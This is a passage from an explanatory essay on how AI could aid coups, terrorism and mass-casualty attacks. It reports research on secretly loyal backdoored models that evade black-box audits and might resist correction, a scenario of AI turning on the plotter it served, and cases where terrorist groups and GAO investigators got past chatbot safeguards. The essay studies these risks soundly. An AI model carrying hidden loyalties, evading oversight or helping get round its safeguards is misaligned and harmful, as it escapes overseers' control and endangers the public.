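Suppose a president wants to dissolve parliament and occupy the capital with three battalions. The figures below are invented, but they show which people automation would remove from the plan.

| People whose cooperation he needs | Today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and junior officers who occupy the capital | 1,800 | 0 |
| Commanders who give them their orders | 15 | 0 |
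| Commanders of nearby units, who must not intervene | 10 | 10 |
| Staff who run television, telephones and payroll | 75 | 5 |
| Engineers who could alter or switch off the robots | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,900 | 25 |

The total falls by almost 99%, to 25 people. No soldier can now refuse to fire on a crowd, but the remaining 25 have more power than before, and the president must keep each of them loyal or afraid.

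Secrecy improves much less than the total suggests. Suppose the president must tell the 15 commanders in advance today, and each has an independent 5% chance of warning parliament. The chance that the secret holds is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 46%. After automation he must tell the 10 engineers instead, and the chance rises to 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%. If AI did the engineers' work as well, he would not have to tell anyone. This is why Forethought focuses so much on AI companies that automate their own research. An army with no human soldiers still has a human check if several people must approve any change to its software.

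Real people don't decide independently. One commander's refusal may encourage others to refuse, and a commander who expects the coup to succeed may stay silent. Both effects make human support harder to predict than the calculation implies, and a president who relied on machines would worry less about them.

### Experiments on secret loyalties

Nobody has publicly found a deliberate secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model. The nearest case is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) requires a secret loyalty to be both intentional and undisclosed, so Grok 4 would not count if xAI's explanation is correct. But the case shows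 that a company can release a model that favors the company owner's opinions without telling its customers.

In the first experiment of its kind, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open-weight models to favour one politician (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models were meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they were meant to behave like ordinary assistants. In test conversations, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when it was meant to, and at most once in 100 conversations when the politician was someone else.

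The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models in five different ways, without looking at their internal workings. They found nothing when they used only the fact that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also used the circumstances that triggered it. Once they used the politician's name, the best method exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one of the three models, and most methods did worse. An automated auditing tool could reliably tell the trained models from ordinary ones only when it had both the name and the circumstances. Even then, one ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits.

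Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was tainted, the model gave seven conversations the highest rating, and five of them were tainted. When one in 32 was tainted, it gave three the highest rating, and one of them was tainted. These numbers are very small, but a single suspicious conversation can be enough to start an investigation. But the auditors must first get the data, and a chief executive who wanted to hide a loyalty would have a strong reason to withhold it.

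The models in the experiment did much less than a coup would require. They encouraged a user to do something harmful, but they didn't make plans or wait for an opportunity. Their behaviour was also less reliable in conversations that differed from their training. Forethought is mainly concerned with a system that serves its master flexibly in any situation, which Lamerton and Roger did not build. They also didn't test methods that examine a model from the inside. Their results support the narrower claim that questioning a model is a poor way to find a loyalty when the auditor doesn't know whom the model serves. Kwon and colleagues add that a model may recognise a test and behave well during it, and that an insider might tamper with the monitoring system as well as the model.

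Few people are in a position to try this. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report on protecting models from tampering, lists terrorists among the possible attackers, but the only method it attributes to them is contaminating public data that developers might later use. Company insiders can reach the training systems directly, and states can recruit insiders or break in.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, lists three conditions that must all hold for a secretly loyal AI to be a serious threat: the training must produce the intended loyalty, the AI must be able to hide it, and the AI must be capable enough and well enough placed to do serious harm. Banerjee thinks that developers have met or nearly met the first condition, and that the third will be met once AI can develop its own successors. It is less certain whether a future AI could hide a loyalty from people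 who monitor its reasoning.

Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. Every secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so auditors can test for loyalty to particular people. Perhaps 25 people are especially likely beneficiaries, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states. The list grows to 500 to 2,000 if auditors include every insider with access to the training systems. The person responsible must also give instructions to an AI researcher, and investigators can look for them in the AI's records. A plotter is unlikely to compromise every company, so a government can compare answers from several companies' models.

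Lamerton and Roger found that the name alone helped auditors only a little, which makes the short list of suspects less reassuring. To do much better, auditors would have to test each name against many possible triggers. With 25 names, 100 triggers and 20 audits for each combination, this would take 50,000 audits, which a large company could probably manage. With 2,000 names and 1,000 triggers, it would take 40 million.

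### Why such a regime might last

Dictatorships often weaken from within. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China became less totalitarian under leaders who rose through their own systems. Succession was a dangerous moment for these regimes. Stalin's successors released large numbers of prisoners, and Mao's dismantled collective farming. Elites also lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. Caplan feared that technology might remove these weaknesses, for example by extending a leader's life or making it easier to select loyal subordinates.

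A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would have no elite that could lose faith in him, and Forethought warns that he could replace even the allies who had helped him take power. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition might shrink until he was its only member. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also leave AI systems behind to pursue his goals after his death.

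It is far from clear that this would make a regime permanent. Instructions that a ruler gives today may not fit a crisis 40 years after his death, and somebody would have to decide what he would have wanted. If his heirs could change the AI's instructions, they would fight over that power as earlier heirs fought over the army, but making the instructions unchangeable would prevent anyone from correcting a mistake. Other countries could also blockade or invade, although Forethought thinks that a group that took over the leading AI country might eventually dominate the rest. We have no historical case to test any of this against. Caplan's evidence shows how earlier totalitarian regimes weakened, which is a reason to worry about removing the causes of that weakening, but we cannot infer from it how long a regime without them would survive.

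### Objections to the argument

In April 2025, Forethought judged that AI was too weak to help much with a coup, but that AI better than human experts was plausible within five or ten years. AI has since progressed quickly at AI research itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still choose the main directions and approve the most important decisions.

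None of this shows that AI can command an army or run a ministry. It is more relevant to secret loyalties, which become easier to insert into models as fewer people help build them. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues worry about misaligned AI and don't discuss coups, but the same shortage of human readers would make an executive's improper order easier to miss. Banerjee hopes investigators can catch plotters through their instructions, but that requires someone independent of the executives to search for those instructions.

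AI might also refuse to help. Claude and ChatGPT already turn down some requests from security services, and a future model might refuse to attack a parliament. Refusals would be a real obstacle for a politician who buys AI from an independent company, but a much smaller one for the company's own leaders. Banerjee notes that senior staff can use internal versions without the usual refusals. A coup could also look harmless until the last moment, because many of the steps towards it, such as lobbying, legal research and buying drones, have legitimate uses.

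Armies may adopt AI too slowly for a robot coup. Generals have good reasons to be cautious about weapons that nobody can override, and other officials have good reasons to stop one person from controlling them all. Forethought replies that a war or an arms race could lead an army to lower its standards. Armies already use AI for other work. According to Kwon and colleagues, millions of military personnel use frontier models on classified networks, and the models help select targets. But a soldier who gets advice from AI can still refuse an order. Slow adoption would make a robot coup much less likely, but it would do little to stop an elected leader from using AI in the civil service.

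Rivals may be strong enough to resist a takeover if several companies have similar AI, because no plotter would have a decisive advantage and opponents could use one company's model to check another's. Forethought accepts that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but still sees a serious risk with several, since executives and officials could exploit their positions in other ways. A small lead might also grow. Some researchers expect fully automated AI research to compress several years of progress into one. If it compressed four years into one, a company six months ahead would have an advantage worth two years of progress at the present pace. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead in this way, though nobody has yet observed such a process.

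Finally, a person who uses AI to seize power may lose that power to the AI. Pistillo and colleagues stress that developers still can't reliably train models to pursue the intended goals. An AI that seemed loyal could help a plotter remove everyone who might have stopped it, and then pursue its own goals. Forethought doesn't consider obedient AI essential to its argument, because a coup that relied on deceptive AI might still succeed for a while.

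Secrecy makes this problem worse for the plotter. Banerjee points out that a loyalty inserted during training must survive any later training, so the plotter may have to make the AI resist correction. If the AI has learned the wrong loyalty, such as support for authoritarian rulers in general, he may be unable to correct it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and the population would lose its freedom whether he or the AI ended up in control.

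## How terrorists and armed groups use AI

Armed groups use the same chatbots as students and office workers, mostly for skills their members lack. They have no civil service to automate or AI company to command. By late 2026, researchers had found AI used in recruiting, planning attacks, obtaining weapons, carrying out attacks and learning from failures. Nearly all of their evidence shows that attackers used AI, but very little of it shows how much more dangerous AI made them.

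### Propaganda and recruitment

Researchers know most about propaganda, partly because propagandists publish their work. In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague cite studies of two movements that use AI widely to make and spread propaganda: the network of Islamic State supporters online and the far-right "accelerationists", who hope to hasten the collapse of society through violence. In 2024, for example, Islamic State supporters circulated news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters.

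Extremists struggle to find an audience, as governments do, but they need a much smaller one. If a video reaches 100,000 people and persuades one in 50,000, it wins over two people. That is far too few for a government trying to swing an election, but enough for an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, expects propaganda and recruitment to remain among terrorists' most important uses of AI, since terrorism has always been a violent form of propaganda.

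A chatbot can also talk to one person at a time. In the annual report for 2023, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation considered seven kinds of terrorist harm from generative AI and made chatbot radicalisation the subject of its overall recommendation. British courts had just dealt with the related case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion, which answered admiringly when he told it he was an assassin. Chail was also mentally ill, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

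LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a chatbot closer to a recruitment tool than that companion, which nobody had designed to recruit terrorists. A self-described National Socialist took an open-weight model without its safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a number with special meaning for neo-Nazis. Adam Hadley, who runs the London charity Tech Against Terrorism, fears what such a chatbot could do to a vulnerable teenager. His organisation found the product but has not shown that it recruited anyone.

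### Inside Boko Haram

Planning happens in private, so researchers who study public channels see little of it. Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, interviewed people who had done it. She had worked on Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, for almost a decade, but says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews still took a lot of trust-building.

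Her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, appeared in July 2026. It is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both main factions, one of which is the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

They told Juelich that the movement had used AI since 2023. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools, so no single company could have ended the practice by closing accounts. Both factions set up dedicated AI units. Islamic State had reportedly offered training since 2023, and its trainers taught Boko Haram commanders how to word requests and get past safeguards. Juelich called this use "institutionalized", according to ADF Magazine. With a training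 course, a unit can replace a skilled chatbot user who is killed or deserts.

Many of the questions were about weapons. Armed groups capture much of their equipment, which comes without anyone to teach them how to use it. Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that members used AI to learn how to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and think up new tactics. Former members said that AI played an important role in learning to arm drones. Members also used it to improve their secrecy.

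Some requests would have looked innocent. For example, members wanted to jump motorcycles over the trenches that protected their targets, and a stunt rider might ask a chatbot for similar advice. Juelich argues that many such small gains can together help an organisation run its violence more effectively.

ISWAP also used AI to analyze failed attacks. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that one former member recalled this analysis teaching the group to send smaller, better-coordinated units instead of large numbers of fighters. A former commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Many insurgents learned to use smaller, better-coordinated units long before chatbots existed, and ISWAP might have too, perhaps after losing more men.

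Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) calls the study one of the first to document in the field how an active terrorist organisation adopted frontier AI. The study's main weakness is that it depends on memory. Juelich held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, when some of the events were about two years old. A former fighter can say that AI improved a bomb, but that doesn't show what the chatbot answered or whether the bomb-maker followed the advice. He may exaggerate how sophisticated his group was, or prefer to talk about a machine's part in the killing rather than his own. People who leave a movement and agree to be interviewed may also differ from those who stay.

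Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, so she could compare accounts, and she heard of similar practices from both factions. This makes it less likely that the accounts were wholly invented. The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence that both factions used AI regularly and taught others to use it, but weaker evidence that AI increased the death toll of any particular attack. Juelich says the cases had not reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about.

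### Plots in Europe and North America

Lone attackers leave evidence of their AI use in chat histories on phones that police later seize. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager over a suspected plan to attack a school and alleged that he had used AI in preparing it. Renard and colleagues collected cases from Europe and North America in which someone had used generative AI to prepare for violence, leaving out propaganda. They found 12 incidents involving 15 people. Six were completed attacks, which killed 12 people in total.

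A killing leads police to search a suspect's devices, and the results tend to become public, while an abandoned plot may never be noticed. It would therefore be wrong to infer that half of all AI-assisted plots succeed.

The set is also small compared with the total number of suspects. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025, and ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 92 perpetrators and suspects in the United States. The 15 people in ICCT's set are equal to less than 3% of the combined total of 578. This comparison is rough because ICCT's cases extend into 2026 and include countries outside the EU and the United States, while many of Europol's arrests were for offences other than planning an attack. The true share is probably higher, because the police do not always look for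 AI use or announce it when they find it.

Small Wars Journal (2025) also noted a rise during 2025 in plots that used AI for research and planning. Some of that rise would have happened even if AI were useless to attackers. As people in general switch from search engines to chatbots, more attackers will use chatbots too, just as most attackers in 2015 used search engines.

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026) counts more than 30 public cases of terrorism and mass violence worldwide in which AI was used as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. One is the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. "Linked to" is a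 loose term here, since it covers both an attacker who could have done nothing without a chatbot and one who ignored its answer.

### Weapons software

Boko Haram's members used AI mainly for advice, but Anthropic has described a group that used it to do technical work. The company's threat report of September 2026 describes six cases in which customers used Claude for conventional weapons work, including one involving a cell of engineers in northern Yemen. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of other missiles.

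The engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They produced software to steer and stabilise a weapon in flight. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the engineers returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the cell, like the consultant in Mali, already had software that runs without Claude, in this case for offline simulations.

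Anthropic does not name the group, but Juelich attributes the work to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls most of northern Yemen. If she is right, the case is weak evidence about ordinary terrorists, because the Houthis govern millions of people and have years of experience with missiles. Anthropic says the customers in its weapons development cases already had the expertise and the hardware. Claude saved the cell from having to find programmers, but this help would not have been useful to a group that had no rocket.

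Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift as the additional harm done with AI, looking at speed, scale and depth. Taken literally, this definition puts the uplift in this case at zero so far, because a rocket that fails its test adds no harm. Yet the cell may well have reached the test months sooner than it would have without Claude, and a count of victims would not reflect this until a later rocket worked.

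The other five cases came from China and Russia, and most involved people who appeared to work for a government or its suppliers. One Chinese user wrote documents and software for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another built software for choosing which air defences to attack first, and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A third gathered public information about American microwave weapons. In Russia, a procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries and to draft emails that concealed who the final buyers were. Anthropic found this kind of work especially hard to detect because each request looked like routine office correspondence. No armed group was involved, but armed groups also have to buy parts from suppliers who wouldn't knowingly sell to them.

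The remaining case is the closest to what Brundage and colleagues feared in 2018. A small team of Russian freelancers set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic thinks the team was not a state body, although it claimed to have government funding. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The team had ties to a university and worked with specialised hardware, so this was not a project for beginners, but it suggests that such projects no longer need the backing of a large arms company.

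### What chatbots give people who ask

Plots and company reports reveal only the attackers who were caught. Another way to study the problem is to pose as an attacker and record the answers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, did this in spring 2026 without telling the companies. It published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

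The investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. The requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them every time and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. GAO has not published the requests or disclosed which chatbot gave which answers.

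To check the information, the investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts. Kevin Walsh of GAO says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander confirmed the explosive devices would detonate. But one answer proposed a date when the expected event was not taking place, and others contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO judged the plans largely viable, but the investigators had assembled them themselves, and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that they also drew on outside sources and their own experience.

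GAO tested each platform only once, so the results can't show how the four companies rank or how often an attacker would succeed. A chatbot that gives way in one attempt out of 20 could have produced the same result as one that gives way every time. The tests do disprove any claim that the safeguards reliably stop a determined user.

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but said that the platforms had combined it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". It did not measure how long the same planning would take without them. Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary web search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

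In its reply, OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from what investigators and outside research supplied. It also reran the requests behind 325 of the answers on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this, and repeating old requests is an easy test to pass, since a real attacker would try something else after a refusal. Google said the tests involved earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since strengthened its safeguards.

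GAO examined four chatbots in depth. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which has almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses. Each question was asked on its own, with no follow-up. The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the material. Tech Against Terrorism judged that around a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. ICCT and DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) both describe this as a third of the models, which is a less alarming claim because it would mean that most models gave no help.

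The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on several other kinds of weapon. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with MiniMax, from China, close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, just above two open-weight models that had lost their safeguards and complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

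Tech Against Terrorism calls these results a conservative minimum. The questions were all in English and covered only 26 of the 151 terrorist uses it has identified, and a real attacker can ask follow-up questions. But the benchmark could also overstate the danger, because it rates only text. An answer that looks usable to an assessor may contain a mistake a beginner would not notice, or leave out the step at which most beginners fail.

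A second edition in October 2026 covered 162 models and 627 questions. LBC reports that only two of the 134 ranked models passed, both from Anthropic, and that 24 gave a complete answer to a user who said he was a terrorist and intended mass harm. In another test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of ten chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses. The organisations behind these two projects campaign for tighter controls, but GAO, which does not, reached a similar result.

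### What AI changed

Until recently, most specialists thought that militants talked about advanced uses of AI more than they practised them. In 2024, ICCT and Leiden University brought 26 experts from eleven countries to The Hague to discuss how terrorists might exploit AI. The experts had to rely on what Leiden University (2024) calls "blue-sky" thinking because there were so few cases to study. In a later article that discussed Boko Haram, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist use of AI in Africa as emerging and not very sophisticated. As late as May 2026, CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reported gains in efficiency but limited evidence of fundamental change.

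Juelich's interviews contradict part of this view. If the former members are right, Boko Haram had AI units and outside trainers while specialists were still describing its use of AI as basic. The specialists had looked mainly at propaganda, which is public, and would not have seen a commander's questions to a chatbot.

The rest of the earlier view has proved more accurate. Boko Haram asked for help with bombs, drones, raids and captured weapons, all of which would have been familiar to it before 2023, and none of its reported uses involved biological weapons. CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", similar to Juelich's description of many small gains. She and the sceptics disagree more about how fast and how thoroughly armed groups have adopted AI than about what they have been able to do with it.

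| Stage | Documented use of AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and propaganda | Text, images, video and at least one extremist chatbot | How many people it persuaded |
| Planning | Boko Haram's raids; 12 plots in Europe and North America | What the planners would have done without AI |
| Weapons | Boko Haram's bombs and drones; missile software in Yemen | Records of the advice in Nigeria; a successful test in Yemen |
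| Execution | Tactical advice to Boko Haram; self-guiding weapons in tests and simulations | Evidence that AI decided the outcome of an attack |
| Review | Boko Haram's failed attacks; the Yemeni rocket test | Whether the next attempt went better because of it |

An attacker who dies in his first attack learns nothing from it, so the review stage matters mainly to organisations. It still deserves more attention than it usually gets, because both of the organisations we know most about used AI to find out why something had failed.

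Attack figures aren't enough to determine what AI contributed. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* records that Nigeria was the only country in its region where attacks and deaths both rose in 2025. AI making Boko Haram deadlier could explain the rise, but so could the army withdrawing from some villages or the two factions fighting each other less. Boko Haram had also already been using AI for about two years by then.

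GNET has suggested that, even when every fact is already public, chatbots may help by joining scattered information into a sequence, checking whether a plan is feasible and making the user more confident that it will work. That confidence could matter a great deal to someone who is hesitating, but it could also ruin a plot if the chatbot is wrong.

To measure any of this, researchers would need a comparison like the one in the washing-machine example, matched to a particular kind of attacker. Without AI, a teenager working alone might have only a search engine, while a commander might have an experienced bomb-maker. Asking volunteers to prepare an attack would be unethical, so researchers would give them harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as planning a rescue across difficult ground. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which volunteers had used AI.

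Such a study needs more people than GAO's four tests had. With the washing machines, 40% of the people who searched the web succeeded, compared with 60% of those who used AI. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If AI raised success from 10% to 50%, about 20 people in each group would be enough.

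A field study would avoid artificial tasks, and it could compare camps that received training in AI use at different times. Suppose that trainers reached some Boko Haram camps a year before others, and that over that year the share of successful raids rose from 40% to 55% in the trained camps and from 40% to 50% in the untrained ones. Something that affected both groups, such as a weaker army, probably caused 10 of the 15 percentage points in the trained camps, so AI can account for at most about 5. Even those 5 would be doubtful if the trainers had gone to the best commanders first. Juelich's interviewees might be able to say when training reached each camp. Researchers would then have to match those dates to reliable records of individual raids, including failed ones, in a region where few outsiders are present to record them.

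## Biological weapons and large cyberattacks by small groups

A bomb harms only the people near it, so a group that wants to kill ten times as many people needs roughly ten times as many bombs. Contagious diseases and malicious software can spread by themselves, far beyond the people or computers first infected. In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked companies in Ukraine through an accounting program. Their software, NotPetya, spread to other countries and paralysed shipping terminals, factories and hospitals. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion.

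The worst scenarios for small groups therefore usually involve biology or hacking. Both have also required scarce expertise. Few people want to commit mass murder, few could build a biological weapon, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will remove this protection by giving intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

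### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and the money to pursue biological weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that his followers should hasten it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the programme with the help of insiders.

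In 1990 the cult drove trucks near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, spraying large volumes of liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice. In 1993 it sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had probably never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Bleek thinks it would have failed even with one, because its members also struggled to grow bacteria and to disperse them.

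The cult's chemical programme killed people when members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* gives the death tolls as eight and 13, with more than 5,000 people taken to hospital after the subway attack.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Even the cult's lead biologist lacked it, having trained with viruses rather than bacteria.

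We can't predict from one strange cult how the next group would fare. Bleek attributes the cult's failure partly to bungling, and notes that it kept trying for years. If Danzig is right about recipes, written advice from AI may help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. But sarin does not spread from person to person, so the amount an attacker can make and release limits the number of deaths.

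### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, any science student could eventually have destroyed a city. Humanity was lucky that real nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to produce, since nobody knew this before doing the research.

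Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crime and coordinating globally. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, a group that would include Aum's leaders. As individuals become able to do more damage, fewer such people are enough to make the world vulnerable.

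Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. It is hard to test because centuries of survival show only that no past invention was both destructive enough and easy enough.

Bostrom's most general remedy is real-time surveillance of everyone, which he argues the world would need to stop any individual from using such a technology. AI could make that surveillance affordable, as the Stasi calculation suggested, but a tyrant could also use it to find his opponents. People might therefore lose their protection against their own governments in exchange for protection against the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom also proposes narrower measures that avoid much of this problem, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories.

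### Which part of the risk AI changes

The risk, measured in expected deaths, is the product of four factors: the number of people who intend an attack, the share of them who can attempt one, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average number of deaths per successful attack. All the figures below are invented.

| | Bomb | Pathogen without AI | Pathogen with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want to cause mass death in a given year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
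| Share able to make an attempt | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Deaths per success | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |

In this example, AI triples the share of people able to try and doubles their chance of success, so expected deaths rise sixfold. AI may also affect the other terms, by encouraging someone who was hesitating or helping an expert design something deadlier, but most of the debate concerns ability and success.

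The invented figures imply that, without AI, one biological attack would succeed every 20 years on average. Even at that rate, there would be about a one in five chance that no attack succeeded in 30 years. A long period without a disaster can therefore occur even when the expected number of deaths is large.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, calculates that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success, and argues that AI help with some of them would leave the total very low. If AI raised the chance for three of the steps to 90%, the total would reach only 4.6%, but that is nearly six times the original chance, and a small probability matters when a successful attack could kill 100,000 people.

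Olvera also assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. With three independent tries at each, the chance of completing all seven steps would be 39%. Real tries are rarely independent, because a group that doesn't understand its mistake will repeat it, as Aum seems to have done. An AI model that correctly diagnosed failures could therefore help more than one that only supplied instructions.

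### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners practical skill. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them safety training but did not teach them the techniques.

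Of the 153 participants, 76 chosen at random could search the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, this result alone can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may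 have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success.

If AI multiplied the chance of success in the invented example by 1.42 and changed nothing else, expected deaths would rise from 5,000 to 7,100. At the two ends of the interval, they would be 3,700 and 13,100. These figures illustrate the uncertainty and are not predictions, because a laboratory task is only part of an attack. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give beginners the skills of virologists, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

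Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers. Researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit, and RAND later read the participants' transcripts and also found that the models often gave bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. They concluded that the participants' lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The trial is therefore less reassuring about later models, because developers can correct wrong advice more easily than they can give a beginner hands-on skill.

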